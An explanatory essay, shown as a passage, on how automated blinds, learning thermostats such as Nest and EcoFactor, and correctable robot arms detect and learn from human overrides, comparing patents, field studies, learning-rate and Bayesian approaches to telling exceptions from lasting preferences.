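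The other studies don't show how people respond when an override fails. In the EPFL and Trondheim rooms, people could not override the automated blinds at all. The Canadian interviews come closer, because employees described corrections that had no effect and also wanted less automation. But Ouf and colleagues asked about both at the same time, so the answers don't show whether one led to the other. They found a correlation of 0.38 between comfort and perceived control, and a badly cooled office could lower both scores. *Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façade*, a 2026 dissertation from TU Delft, connects automation that ignores occupants' comfort with dissatisfaction and frequent overrides, but it doesn't cover what happens when those overrides fail.

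People who often override automatic blinds do not necessarily give up on the automation. The Italian volunteers kept adjusting the blinds during the automatic periods but still preferred those periods overall. De la Barra and colleagues also cite a Swiss experiment in which people intervened as often with an automatic system as with a manual one, which may mean that some people like to adjust things.

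These studies show only that dissatisfaction, overriding and switching off tend to occur together. It is plausible that failed corrections cause people to give up on automation, but a proper test would need to record when each office's blind moved, when someone overrode it, when the automation moved it back and when the person switched the automation off. Total counts don't show that order. A better test would assign some offices overrides that last 30 minutes and others overrides that last all day, then compare how soon occupants disable the system.

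### One blind, several people

In a shared room, an override that helps one person can disturb another. In the Italian office, complaints about too little daylight or view came especially from people 8.5 to 10 metres from the glass. Opening the slats would have given them more light but also let more sun in on the people 2.5 metres from the glass, who had by far the most hours above 27°C when the blinds were under manual control. People at the far desks also felt that they had little control over the blinds.

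When one person disables the automation in a shared office, everyone loses it, including colleagues who were content with it. In principle, overrides are also harder to learn from there. If one person opens the slats every morning and another closes them, a system that treats both as the same user will register contradictory preferences. De la Barra and colleagues mention a proposal to give each occupant a separate profile, but how to combine several profiles into one blind position remains unsolved. They found only a few studies of shared offices.

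Shared rooms also make reversions harder to trace. Someone who lowers a blind, goes to a meeting and returns to find it open may blame the automation when a colleague opened it. Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues (2016) studied blinds that signal what they are about to do in *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving*. Such signals might reduce this confusion, but the building would still need rules for whose wish prevails, and the people in the room would need to know them.

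## How a thermostat detects an override and turns it into a schedule

The software behind a thermostat can't always identify who changed the setpoint. It may record a drop from 74°F to 72°F without recording who made the change, and it can't learn from an override it hasn't recognised.

EcoFactor, which developed software for controlling thermostats over the internet, patented a way to detect overrides. Nest Labs, the original maker of the Nest thermostat, patented a way to turn overrides into a learned schedule. The patents are far more detailed than a user manual, but each describes several versions of its method, and the thermostats on sale may have used any of them or none.

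### Finding the override

According to EcoFactor's patent, *System, method and apparatus for identifying manual inputs to and adaptive programming* (2013), most thermostats did not record manual changes or report them, even if they could communicate with a server. EcoFactor's server could read the current setpoint. However, it often changed setpoints itself, so a new number didn't prove that anyone had touched the dial. The patent's solution is to subtract every change that the server already knows about:

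M = dA − dS − sC

Here dA is the change in the actual setpoint since the previous reading, and dS is the scheduled change over the same interval. The last term, sC, is the net effect of any other changes the server's algorithms made, for example to save energy. If M is zero, the server's own actions account for the whole change. Otherwise, the server logs an override.

Suppose an air conditioner is set to 74°F, with no scheduled change due. One algorithm adds 2°F to save energy and another subtracts 1°F because of the weather, so the next setpoint reading should be 75°F. Instead it is 72°F. M is the actual change minus the scheduled change and the algorithms' net change, or −2 − 0 − 1 = −3. The server logs an override by someone who wanted the room 3°F cooler than planned.

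The rule can also miss an override. Suppose the server raises the setpoint from 74°F to 76°F to save energy, and between the same two readings a resident who feels chilly turns the dial to 76°F. The setpoint has risen by exactly the planned 2°F, so M is zero and the server doesn't record the resident's choice. When the energy-saving measure ends, the server undoes that choice by returning the setpoint to 74°F.

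The end of an override causes a different error. Suppose a resident has lowered the setpoint from 74°F to 72°F, and at 6 p.m. the schedule moves from 74°F to 70°F. The thermostat returns to the schedule, so the actual setpoint falls by 2°F while the scheduled one falls by 4°F. M is −2 + 4, or +2. The formula as written therefore treats an ordinary expiry as a new override by someone who wants a warmer room. A working system would have to treat the return to the schedule as one of its own changes.

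M measures a departure from the server's plan, whatever the cause, so this rule would have logged the faulty night-time setpoint changes in the *Genie* building as overrides.

### Interpreting the override

After logging an override, EcoFactor's server looks up the conditions at the time, including indoor and outdoor temperature, humidity, cloud cover and wind. The patent suggests recording these every 60 seconds. The idea is that such conditions partly explain overrides, so a system that could use them to predict an override could change the temperature before the user does.

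The server then applies a set of rules, and the patent gives two examples. In the first, if it is above 85°F outside, the room is more than 2°F above the setpoint and someone lowers the setpoint by at least 3°F, the thermostat returns to the original setpoint after two hours. This rule treats the override as an exception. It is probably based on the assumption that people who come into a hot room choose a lower temperature than they want, hoping to cool down faster. If a resident did want the lower temperature, the return is a silent reversion unless the company has explained the rule.

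In the second example, a heating schedule is due to switch from "away" to "home" within two hours. If someone raises the setpoint by at least 2°F, the server switches to the "home" setting immediately, on the assumption that the resident has come home early. If the away setting is 62°F and the home setting is 70°F, a resident who asks for 65°F gets 70°F. The rule corrects the timing of the schedule but replaces the temperature the resident chose.

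Both rules assume that overrides follow predictably from conditions, a pattern that the researcher whom ASHRAE interviewed had looked for without success.

EcoFactor's patent describes a more cautious process for long-term changes. The server reviews recent overrides, giving more weight to the newest so that it can adapt quickly to changes such as a new work schedule. If the overrides justify changing the thermostat's schedule, the server checks whether the customer has allowed it to change settings on its own. If so, it rewrites the schedule. Otherwise, it sends a recommendation by email or through the company's website.

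This check applies to schedule changes but not to the rules for interpreting overrides, which the server revises in an earlier step without the customer's approval. A customer who refuses all automatic schedule changes could therefore still find that overrides end sooner than before.

### From a day of overrides to a schedule

A thermostat that registers turns of its own dial doesn't need EcoFactor's formula to detect an override. The difficulty is deciding how a day's turns should change the following week's schedule. *Automated control-schedule acquisition within an intelligent controller* (Matsuoka, Lee and colleagues, 2014) describes a thermostat that stores both overrides, which take effect at once, and schedule edits, which can take effect later. It processes them together once a day, at about 11:50 p.m., to keep the schedule fairly current without draining the battery.

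Matsuoka and colleagues reject the simplest method, adding every override to the schedule, because it would produce a ragged schedule that few people want and that the equipment might be unable to follow. For example, the schedule might include two temperatures 10°F apart within 15 minutes, when the heating can raise the temperature by only 5°F an hour.

The design therefore groups changes that are close together in time. In its general form, each group, or cluster, contains both the day's overrides and the setpoints already in the schedule. The software looks for a trend and reduces the cluster to at most two setpoints:

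- If most of the changes go up, it keeps one setpoint, at the time of the first change and the highest temperature in the cluster. If most go down, it uses the lowest.
- If the temperature goes up and later comes down, or the reverse, it keeps two setpoints, one for each change.
- If there is no clear direction, it keeps none, and the earlier temperature continues.

If one person in a shared home turns the heating up twice in an hour and another turns it down twice, the thermostat follows all four overrides at the time but learns nothing from them. That is a reasonable response to contradictory instructions, but neither person can tell why the schedule stays the same.

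The patent's worked example for a home thermostat uses a simpler version that clusters the day's inputs before comparing them with the existing schedule. Changes less than 30 minutes apart form a cluster, which usually becomes one setpoint with the time of the first change and the temperature of the last. When a resident chooses 76°F at 7:30 on a Tuesday morning and 72°F about ten minutes later, the setpoint becomes 72°F at 7:30, which is probably what the resident wanted.

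The same method can also discard a schedule edit. The resident chooses 76°F at 11:30, the schedule changes to 71°F at noon because of an edit made that morning, and the resident chooses 78°F at 12:15. The software combines all three into 78°F at 11:30. The new schedule therefore starts 78°F 45 minutes before the resident first chose it, and the noon change to 71°F is gone. If someone edits the schedule later in the day for a time that has already passed, that edit takes priority over the overrides near it.

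### Copying to other days and removing small differences

The software next copies the new setpoints to other days. It copies only setpoints whose temperature came from an override, because a person who edits the schedule by hand has probably already entered the setting for every day they want it.

Which days the thermostat copies an override to depends partly on when it began learning. If it began on a Monday, it copies an override on any weekday to all five weekdays. If it began on a Sunday, it copies overrides from that Sunday, Monday and Tuesday to all seven days. A Monday override could therefore affect Saturdays in one home but not in another where the thermostat was installed a day later. The weekday rule matches what happened to the sales manager in Texas, whose Wednesday setting spread to the other four weekdays.

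Finally, the software simplifies the schedule. It removes a setpoint if it is within 1°F of the one before it after both are rounded to the nearest degree, so 77.6°F and 79.4°F count as 1°F apart. It also tries to keep setpoints at least an hour apart by moving or deleting some.

These rules can erase a small but deliberate correction. If the evening setting is 70°F from 5 p.m. and a resident turns it up to 71°F at 7 p.m. every day, the software deletes the new setpoint each night. The resident may conclude that the thermostat has stopped learning.

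The software can also treat the same correction differently on different days. In the example, the resident adjusted the temperature on Tuesday, when the schedule already had 73°F at 6:45 a.m. and 65°F at 8:15 a.m. The software deleted the new 72°F setpoint at 7:30 because it was within 1°F of the earlier setting and less than an hour before the next. But it had already copied the setpoint to Wednesday, where the existing settings fell at different times. There it moved the copy later and deleted the setting that followed. As a result, the adjustment changed Wednesday's schedule but not Tuesday's.

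Matsuoka and colleagues include one protection against this kind of rewriting. In some versions, setpoints that a user enters by hand become *anchor setpoints*, which learning can't override, because people expect the settings they enter to stay as they are. The user doesn't have to repeat the correction, but does have to know that editing the schedule has a different effect from turning the dial. The anchor protects the setting only from the learning feature, so an away mode could still replace it for an afternoon.

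### Aggressive and steady-state learning

So far, a single override has been enough to change the schedule. Matsuoka and colleagues call this *aggressive learning*, and it is meant to produce a roughly suitable schedule within a few days. In one version, it ends once two days have passed and someone has entered a temperature in at least ten separate one-hour periods. A family that rarely touches the dial would stay in this phase longer, so each of its few overrides would have more effect.

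The patent also describes an earlier phase in which the thermostat ignores manual changes, because new owners often make them by accident while exploring the controls. Such a phase might have prevented the software developer in Minnesota from getting a chaotic schedule in his first week.

Next comes *steady-state learning*, in which the software looks for patterns in at least two weeks of overrides before changing the schedule. The next section covers the statistical case for waiting. When the software finds two similar changes, the days on which they occurred determine how widely it applies them:

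| Similar changes on | Days the schedule changes |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Monday to Friday |
| Two Tuesdays in a row | Tuesdays |
| Saturday and Sunday | Saturday and Sunday |
| Friday and Saturday | All seven days |

Learning becomes more conservative over time. If a day's overrides would produce a schedule very different from recent ones, the software can store them and wait for more evidence. A sudden but lasting change in preference, such as after the birth of a child, would at first look the same as one unusual day.

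Under this design, the thermostat can also restore old settings. It can save a schedule at the end of January and load it again the following January, which makes sense if the household's needs follow the seasons. But a resident who had taught the thermostat a lower temperature in December could find last winter's higher one back on January 1, even though the system had learned the correction properly. A remote instruction from the electricity company could also change the schedule.

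### Undoing overrides to get more of them

The patent has four rules for when an override should end, all of which eventually return control to the schedule. During aggressive learning, the thermostat can also let the temperature drift back quickly after an override to "compel" the user to enter a temperature again. Matsuoka and colleagues call this relaxation. In one version, an override lasts at most two hours before the thermostat returns to the schedule or, for the first few days, to the setting that uses the least energy. During steady-state learning, there is an optional limit of four hours.

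A related patent, *Energy efficiency promoting schedule learning algorithms for intelligent thermostat* (2016), describes a resident's day with overrides that expire after two hours. The thermostat starts at a constant 62°F in winter, which its designers chose because most people would find it somewhat uncomfortable. The resident turns it up to 72°F at 7:15 a.m. and later leaves for work. At 5:20 p.m. the resident comes home and chooses 68°F. That override expires at 7:20, and at 7:45 the resident turns the heating up again, to 69°F. The last override expires at 9:45, around bedtime.

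The software uses this day's data to create a schedule of 72°F for two hours in the morning and 69°F from the resident's return until 9:45 p.m. It ignores the 25 minutes in the evening when the thermostat had gone back to 62°F. The second evening override showed that the resident still wanted heat. If the first one had lasted all night, the software could not have determined when the resident stopped needing heat.

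The method also ignores choices that it treats as mistakes. If the resident chooses 77°F and changes it to 72°F half an hour later, the software ignores the first choice. It also ignores an override that the resident cancels after about 20 minutes.

The thermostat reverts the override by design, but it tells the user. Its screen shows a message that it is learning and counts down the minutes until the override expires. According to the patent, overrides shorter than 30 minutes annoyed people too much, while those longer than six hours produced wasteful schedules because they continued while people were asleep or out. The preferred range is 1.5 to 3 hours. The patent gives no data for these limits. The method also has a weakness, because if someone got tired of turning the dial and put on a sweater instead, the thermostat would learn to keep the house cold.

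The patents don't show that any Nest on sale used such a timer, so they can't explain why the designer in Michigan lost the 75°F setting. Google says in its current instructions for the older learning models that, on the first day, the thermostat holds a chosen temperature until someone changes it, which suggests that those models don't use the timer.

### The 2014 redesign

Nest changed its learning method substantially in November 2014. Nest Labs' white paper *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014) describes a household that installed the thermostat in mid-December and preferred 72°F at 9 a.m. After a few weeks, someone repeatedly turned it down to 69°F. The company says the old algorithm would have missed this change, while the new one moved the 9 a.m. setpoint to 69°F.

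The paper does not explain why the old algorithm would have failed. Under the rules in the 2014 patent, similar changes on two consecutive days should have been enough. Either the household's changes were too irregular to match, or the product did not follow the patent.

Nest's solution was a new algorithm that considered the user's entire history of changes, the room temperature, and whether anyone was home. It also assumed that a lack of changes was a sign of satisfaction, and it gave more weight than before to changes that saved energy. The household's move from 72°F to 69°F in winter saved energy, so the example doesn't show whether the algorithm would have learned a move from 69°F to 72°F as quickly. Nest wrote only that it would not resist people who preferred more comfortable temperatures.

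To test the redesign, Nest ran a six-week trial in late summer, when most participants were using air conditioning. It told everyone that they were getting a new version, but gave half of them the old algorithm as a placebo. These are the company's figures:

| Average over six weeks | Old algorithm | New algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature adjustments | 33.31 | 30.74 | 8% fewer |
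| Schedule edits | 1.69 | 1.16 | 31% fewer |

The difference in adjustments is small, about one fewer every 16 days. Schedule edits fell by a larger percentage, but this amounts to roughly one fewer edit for every two participants. Nest did not report how many people took part or whether either difference was statistically significant. A few people who edited their schedules often could have greatly affected an average as low as 1.69. The trial lasted six weeks, so it did not cover a change of season, one of the problems the redesign was meant to solve.

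The follow-up survey shows that the placebo was still a good idea. Of the people who had the new algorithm, 46% preferred it to the previous version. But 36% of the placebo group also preferred their supposedly new algorithm, which hadn't changed. Being told about an improvement was apparently enough to make many people notice one, so without a placebo group, the survey would have made the redesign look far more popular than it was.

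Nest Labs also estimated energy savings by running both algorithms on past dial turns from thermostats whose owners had turned learning off soon after installation. The company wanted data that reflected people's own preferences, and when learning is on, people turn the dial partly in response to what the thermostat has already learned. A learning thermostat has the same problem in normal use, because some of the overrides it learns from are reactions to its own earlier mistakes.

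### What Google documents now

The fullest account of current behaviour covers the Nest Thermostat E and the Nest Learning Thermostat up to the third generation. After the first week, these models learn only from repeated changes. Google's examples match the patent's steady-state rules, including the one that applies a change made on both a weekday and an adjacent weekend day to the whole week. If a family turns the heating up for guests on Friday and Saturday evening, the thermostat could therefore schedule that temperature for every day. The same change on Saturday and Sunday would affect only weekends.

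The thermostat learns separate schedules for heating and cooling. When someone switches to a new mode for the first time, it returns to sensitive learning for a total of seven days in that mode. A family that has used the thermostat all winter might therefore expect a single override to leave the schedule unchanged, and be surprised when one changes it in the first hot week of summer.

Two protections in the current rules resemble ideas from the patents and the early trials. Manual schedule edits act like anchor setpoints because learning doesn't change them. According to Google, the Auto-Schedule feature also uses only temperatures that a person has chosen at least once. Before the first Nest went on sale, the company tried lowering the temperature to levels that users had never set, and the users disliked it. The thermostat can still use a familiar temperature at the wrong time, or one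 that only a visitor has chosen.

Google's *Learn about Nest thermostat software update history* dates the fourth-generation model to August 2024. That model uses a different system called Smart Schedule, which starts with a default schedule that the user can change or decline during setup. Nest had moved away from default schedules after its early trials, in which people over-adjusted the schedule they were given and used more energy than if they had started with none.

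Smart Schedule learns from adjustments and from which temperatures people choose most often. Google's *The Nest Learning Thermostat is smarter and sleeker than ever* adds that Smart Schedule can detect a change of routine from motion in the home, such as someone returning earlier than usual. It can also use the location of the resident's phone to change when the sleep temperature begins or to add energy-saving periods. The schedule can therefore change even when nobody touches the thermostat. Google's guide to Smart Schedule does not specify how many similar changes alter the schedule, so owners of the newest model know less about this than owners of older ones.

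On older models, a learned change spreads to other days at about the same time of day, but on the new one it could spread to any time that uses the same preset. The new schedule consists of presets such as Comfort, Eco and Sleep, each with its own temperature. According to Google's *Temperature schedules for the Nest thermostat*, editing a preset changes it everywhere it appears in the schedule. Smart Schedule can update a preset after learning from someone's adjustments. If that works like a manual edit, a correction to the Comfort temperature on weekday evenings would also apply on Saturday mornings when both use that preset.

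The new model's learning is easier to follow. A message can appear when the thermostat is learning from a temperature adjustment, and another may follow when it changes a preset or moves or adds an event. The Suggestions setting, which requires approval first, resembles EcoFactor's permission check. But Google notes that when push notifications are off, suggestions go to an inbox in the app. A resident who never opens that inbox could repeat the same correction for weeks, because the thermostat won't learn it without approval.

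## Whether an override is noise, an exception or a lasting preference

A Nest may wait for a second similar override before changing its schedule because a single override is hard to interpret. Suppose the schedule sets a living room to 70°F at 7 p.m. and someone turns the dial to 72°F. The thermostat records the 2°F rise, but not whether that person has a cold, is expecting a guest, now prefers warmer evenings or knocked the dial by accident.

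### Four readings of the same override

*Noise* is an action that carries no information about what the person wants, such as a slip of the hand or an idle turn of the dial. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) models this mathematically for robots that people can push. A robot that treats pushes as random disturbances assigns every push the same probability, whatever the person's goal. A push is then not evidence for any goal, and the robot has no reason to change its plan.

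A resident who wants 72°F tonight is making an exception if they would still choose 70°F on an ordinary evening, and has a lasting preference if they would choose 72°F on ordinary evenings too.

A *repair* replaces a setting that the same person made earlier. For example, someone sets the thermostat to 74°F at 6:30, finds the room stuffy at 7, and turns it down to 72°F. This shows that 74°F was a mistake but not how long 72°F should last, so a repair can also be an exception or a lasting preference.

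An exception leaves the user's ordinary preference intact. *PairPref* (2026), a test for AI assistants with memory, isolates the effect of circumstances by pairing test cases that have the same stored preference and the same request but different situations. The assistant should follow the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. A thermostat that changes its stored preference from 70°F to 72°F after one cold evening discards a preference that still holds.

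For coding agents, Zhou and colleagues rely on the user's wording. They treat "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" as a temporary constraint and "from now on, be more detailed" as a lasting change. Their software must support every rule it stores with an exact quotation from the user's message, and a turn of the dial has no words to quote.

### The case for waiting

Under any of these readings except noise, the thermostat should go to 72°F tonight. The disagreement is about tomorrow's schedule. The argument for discounting a single override has three premises, each open to objection:

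- **Most single overrides don't express lasting preferences.** This is plausible for people who adjust the dial often. It is less convincing for someone who touches it twice a year, whose rare override probably means more.
- **A wrong lesson costs more than a late one.** A wrong lesson affects every evening until someone notices, while a late one costs another turn of the dial. But the second turn is only cheap for people who can easily reach and read the thermostat.
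- **People with a lasting preference will repeat the override.** Some give up instead. Exceptions can also repeat, as they did for the Californian family whose daughter came to stay.

People may not keep correcting a system that performs poorly. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which people missed an average of 11.3% of necessary corrections when a robot performed poorly, but only 2.8% when it performed well. If residents behave similarly, a thermostat with a bad schedule will receive fewer of the repeated overrides it needs to change that schedule.

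### The case for learning at once

The opposing argument also has three premises:

- **An override takes effort, so people make one only when something matters to them.** Pushing a heavy robot arm takes effort, but turning a dial takes very little. Even with robots, people make corrections that they don't need to make. In the same experiment, the average rate of unnecessary corrections was 9.8% with the competent robot and 2.0% with the poor one.
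- **The need for an override shows that the system's plan was wrong.** It may have been wrong only tonight. The plan may also have been the resident's own, entered an hour earlier.
- **A person's direct choice is better evidence than the system's guess.** This is a strong point when the schedule is a factory default. It weakens as the schedule comes to reflect many earlier choices, because one new choice then competes with a record of old ones.

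The last premise supports learning quickly at first and more cautiously later, as the Nest does. But it doesn't establish when to switch, and if someone's preferences change in the third year, the system will be slow to adapt.

### What a fixed learning rate costs

A simple way to learn from overrides is to move the schedule part of the way towards each one:

new s = s + α(o − s)

Here s is the scheduled temperature, o is the temperature the person chose, and α, the *learning rate*, is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the schedule never changes, and at α = 1 it copies every override.

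Take a resident who now wants 72°F on a schedule of 70°F, and who chooses 72°F each time. The gap starts at 2°F and shrinks by the same proportion with every override, so after n overrides it is 2(1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, it is 0.51°F after 13 overrides and 0.46°F after 14. With α = 0.5, it is 1°F after one and 0.5°F after two. But the same formula applies if a guest chose 72°F and the resident still wants 70°F:

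| Learning rate α | Overrides needed to come within 0.5°F | Change after one guest's visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 0.2°F |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.6°F |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0°F |

Any increase in α that helps the resident with a new preference also gives the guest more influence. But the slow setting can take weeks to adapt. *Data-Driven Occupant-Thermostat Override Models for Winter Heating in Quebec* (Kaspar, Ouf and Eicker, 2024) reports a typical rate of about one override every two days. At that rate, 14 overrides take four weeks, even if they all concern the same hour of the day.

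Averaging can also produce a temperature that neither person chose. After the guest's visit, a thermostat with α = 0.5 schedules 71°F, and the formula doesn't move it back when the guest leaves. The resident has to turn the dial to 70°F, and that override removes only half of the error.

### Counting repetitions

A better method estimates the probability that a change is lasting and leaves the schedule alone until that probability is high enough. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate after each repetition.

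Suppose that one in five overrides of this kind expresses a lasting preference, so the probability after the first override is 0.2. If the preference is lasting, the person repeats the override the next day with a probability of 0.9. If it isn't, the probability of a repetition is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements. After a second override, the probability that the preference is lasting is

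(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

A third override the next day raises it to 0.162 / 0.170, or about 0.95. The method filters out a guest's one-evening stay but detects a lasting change within three days. No fixed learning rate in the table does both.

Whether a 0.69 probability of a lasting preference is high enough to act on depends on how harmful each mistake is. After one override, the odds are four to one against a lasting preference, so the thermostat should adopt it at once only if missing a real preference is more than four times as harmful as learning a false one. After two overrides, the odds are nine to four in favour, so it should adopt the preference unless learning a false one is more than 2.25 times as harmful as missing a real one. Under these assumptions, Nest's rule of waiting for two similar changes is reasonable, but the thermostat should wait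 for a third if the household strongly dislikes unexpected schedule changes.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance that an exception repeats the next day. If a guest stays for two weeks, that chance is perhaps 0.8, not 0.1. With that figure, the probability of a lasting preference rises only from 0.20 to 0.22 after the second override and 0.24 after the third. Repetition is weak evidence here because a long exception and a lasting preference both produce it. A thermostat that still assumes 0.1 will calculate a probability of 0.95 after the third override and may well be wrong.

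Evenings away from home cause the opposite error. In the original example, an evening without the override lowers the probability from 0.20 to 0.03, and an override the next evening only brings it back to 0.20. If someone wants 72°F permanently but is home every other evening, the probability would never rise above 0.20. The method should count only evenings when someone is at home, which requires a reliable way to detect people.

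### What the ecobee logs contain

Kane and Sharma provide some of the evidence needed to replace these invented numbers. They had logs up to September 2018 from 27,764 ecobee thermostats whose owners had agreed to share their data. Their main analysis used the 1,410 homes, mostly in the United States, that reported a single occupant. This avoids confusing one person's change of mind with a disagreement between two people.

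Over half of the manual changes, which averaged 0.9 a day, replaced the person's own earlier setting. Some of these were repairs. Others may have ended an exception, as when someone turns the heating up for a visitor at 6 p.m. and back down at 9. Turning it back down is good evidence that the first change was an exception, but a system that treats each override separately would miss it. Automatic expiry would remove this evidence, because the resident would no longer need to turn the heating down.

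Corrections often come in quick succession. Within an hour of an initial manual change, about 28% of users made no further change, 52% made one more, and 20% made several. A learning system should therefore wait before learning from a new setting. The 30-minute gap that separates clusters of changes in the Nest patent might be too short for people who take most of an hour to realize they chose badly.

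Kane and Sharma also measured how long people took to override a setting. They used changes made within two hours of the previous one, while someone appeared to be at home throughout. Half of the 2°F overrides came within about 30 minutes, and half of the 8°F overrides within about 15. For increases during the heating season, they fitted the curve

t = 0.58 × e^(−0.074d)

where d is the size of the override in degrees Fahrenheit and t is the median delay, which works out in hours. The curve gives 30 minutes for 2°F but 19 minutes for 8°F, so it somewhat overstates the delay before large overrides.

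Kane and Sharma think greater discomfort makes people act sooner. If so, a large, fast override is unlikely to be noise. But discomfort can't explain all the quick overrides, since about 24% came within ten minutes of the previous change, often before the room could have warmed or cooled much. They suggest that people noticed the new setting or expected it. About 43% of manual changes in the heating season reduced energy use, which fits someone going to bed early or leaving for work better than someone who feels cold.

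The timing figures depend on imperfect motion sensors. Kane and Sharma cite research in which such sensors detected people only 33% of the time they were present, so the two researchers filled gaps of up to 30 minutes in the occupancy data. A longer limit would have produced longer delays. The main pattern holds in the full sample, where the median delays in heating were 30 minutes for 2°F and 17 minutes for 8°F.

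Discomfort was also hard to isolate in Quebec. Kaspar and colleagues started with 701 homes and kept the 119 where people were at least somewhat more likely to raise the setpoint when the room was cold. The researchers mention habit, saving energy and inefficient use of the thermostat as other possible reasons for overrides. Discomfort may still have mattered in the other 582 homes, because overrides are rare and rare events tend to correlate weakly with any single measurement.

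Even among the 119 homes, people raised the setpoint at different room temperatures, averaging 21.0°C in 64 homes and 19.2°C in the other 55. An increase in a 20°C room would be ordinary in the first group and unusual in the second. A system that starts with the same assumptions for every household will misread overrides in one of the groups.

### People who use a thermostat as a valve

A person can deliberately override a thermostat with a temperature that nobody wants, because many people believe that a higher setting heats a room faster. Kane and Sharma call this belief the *valve theory*, following a 1986 paper by Kempton, and trace it to steam radiators, which gave more heat when someone opened the valve further. With most home thermostats, a higher setting only makes the heating run longer.

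Suppose a resident comes home to a room at 64°F and wants it at 70°F, which is also the scheduled temperature. The heating warms the room by 4°F an hour. The resident sets it to 78°F, hoping to warm the room faster, but the room still takes an hour and a half to reach 70°F, as it would have with the setting at 70°F. If the resident is still awake and nearby, they then turn the setting back down. Otherwise the room keeps warming towards 78°F.

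With a learning rate of 0.5, the thermostat would raise its schedule from 70°F to 74°F, even though the old schedule was right. Counting repetitions can make the error worse. If the resident enters 78°F every evening, by the third day the Bayesian method gives a 95% probability that 78°F is a lasting preference. The habit may well be lasting, but the resident has never wanted a room at 78°F. EcoFactor's rule of cancelling a large override after two hours in hot weather offers some protection, but it also cancels the overrides of people who mean what they enter.

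Kane and Sharma cite an estimate that about 30% of people hold the valve theory. They suggest that the 20% of users who made several changes in a row showed signs of it, but those users might have misjudged what would feel comfortable. The theory also complicates their finding about speed, because they assume that people are comfortable at the temperature they choose and so treat the size of an override as a measure of discomfort. Some of the 8°F overrides may have come from people who were only 3°F too cold but wanted to warm up faster.

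### When a person pushes a robot

Roboticists have studied the same problem in robots that undo a correction within seconds. A robot arm is carrying a mug too high above a table, and a person pushes the arm down. Under a common method called impedance control, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. The person has to keep pushing until the task is over to keep the mug low.

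Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argue that such a push is usually intentional and therefore informative. If someone had to intervene, the robot's objective was probably wrong, and it should change the rest of its movement accordingly. Their robot scores each possible path on features such as closeness to the table, and gives each feature a weight. After a push, it updates the weights:

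new θ = θ + α(Φ(pushed path) − Φ(planned path))

Here θ is the list of weights and Φ is the list of feature scores for a path. The robot estimates the pushed path by spreading the effect of the push over neighbouring parts of the planned path. If the pushed path stays closer to the table, the robot raises the weight on closeness and plans a new path that stays low even where nobody pushed.

The formula resembles the thermostat update, but it adjusts the robot's estimate of why the person intervened rather than a temperature for a particular time. The robot also uses that estimate in situations the person never corrected, whether or not the estimate is right.

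In a study, ten participants pushed the arm as it carried a cup, to keep the cup upright in one task, close to the table in another and away from a laptop in a third. They needed significantly less force and time when the robot learned from their pushes. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding at 5.1 and the ordinary robot's at 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable, rating it 4.7 and the ordinary robot 4.9. One participant said that after a hard push it sometimes seemed "to fall into another mode".

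These results support learning from corrections known to be intentional. The researchers showed participants the desired path beforehand and asked them to correct the robot with as little effort as possible, which made idle pushes and changes of mind unlikely. The study did not test later tasks, and Bajcsy and colleagues leave open when a robot should apply what it has learned to them, which requires deciding whether a correction was an exception or a lasting preference.

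### Learning more than the person intended

Even an intentional push can contain noise. Someone who pushes a mug towards the table may also tilt it by accident. If the push raises the closeness score by 0.3 and the tilt score by 0.1, the formula increases both weights, so the robot learns to hold the mug lower and to tilt it.

Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning by updating only the feature that changed most. In simulations with a clumsy user, this rule lowered the average number of time steps that needed correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with 12 people, it worked better than the original formula when both the cup's height and angle were wrong. When only the height was wrong, it protected the angle but learned the height less accurately.

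The study's questionnaire also included the item "Sometimes my corrections were just meant to fix the effect of previous corrections". On the group of questions that included this item, people reported less need to undo things with the more selective rule. It would be a mistake to count corrections that only repair earlier ones as new evidence about the original plan.

One solution is to interpret related corrections together. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li and Canberk (2021) compared this with two other ways a robot could interpret people's pushes: treating each push as independent, or waiting for the final path. Users conveyed their goals best when the robot considered the whole sequence during the task. A thermostat using this approach would treat a setting of 74°F followed by 72°F as one decision, not as two requests for a warmer room.

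### Corrections that no known preference explains

A system can also misread a clear correction because it has no way to represent the reason for it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, and the push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay low.

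Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. The robot calculates the gentlest push that would have lowered the arm by the same amount. If the person pushed almost straight down, the actual effort is close to this minimum and the correction was probably about height. If the person pushed mostly sideways, a much gentler push would have been enough, so something else was probably the reason. The measure is

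β = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent and k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can act. A small difference in effort gives a high β. The robot converts β into a probability that the correction concerned something it can represent, and reduces its learning accordingly. If that probability is zero, the weights stay as they were.

In a study with 12 participants, this method significantly reduced errors when people corrected something outside the robot's model. It performed no worse than ordinary learning when they corrected something inside it. Participants also noticed less unintended learning.

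However, a robot that learns nothing from a correction goes back to its old plan. The person sees their correction undone, even though the robot was right not to draw a false conclusion. A later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), discusses two responses. A robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while a robot assisting nearby could dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing the correction suits an accidental bump, but not a person who wants more space.

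The 2020 paper also describes a limit of the method. A person may want something that the robot's model doesn't include but can still fit fairly well, so the robot mistakes a missing concept for slight clumsiness on the person's part. This is more likely with more flexible models, because they can fit almost any single input. A thermostat that stores temperatures only by time of day has the same weakness, because it can always fit an override into its schedule, even when the real reason was a visitor or a fever.

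### Using timing and circumstances as evidence

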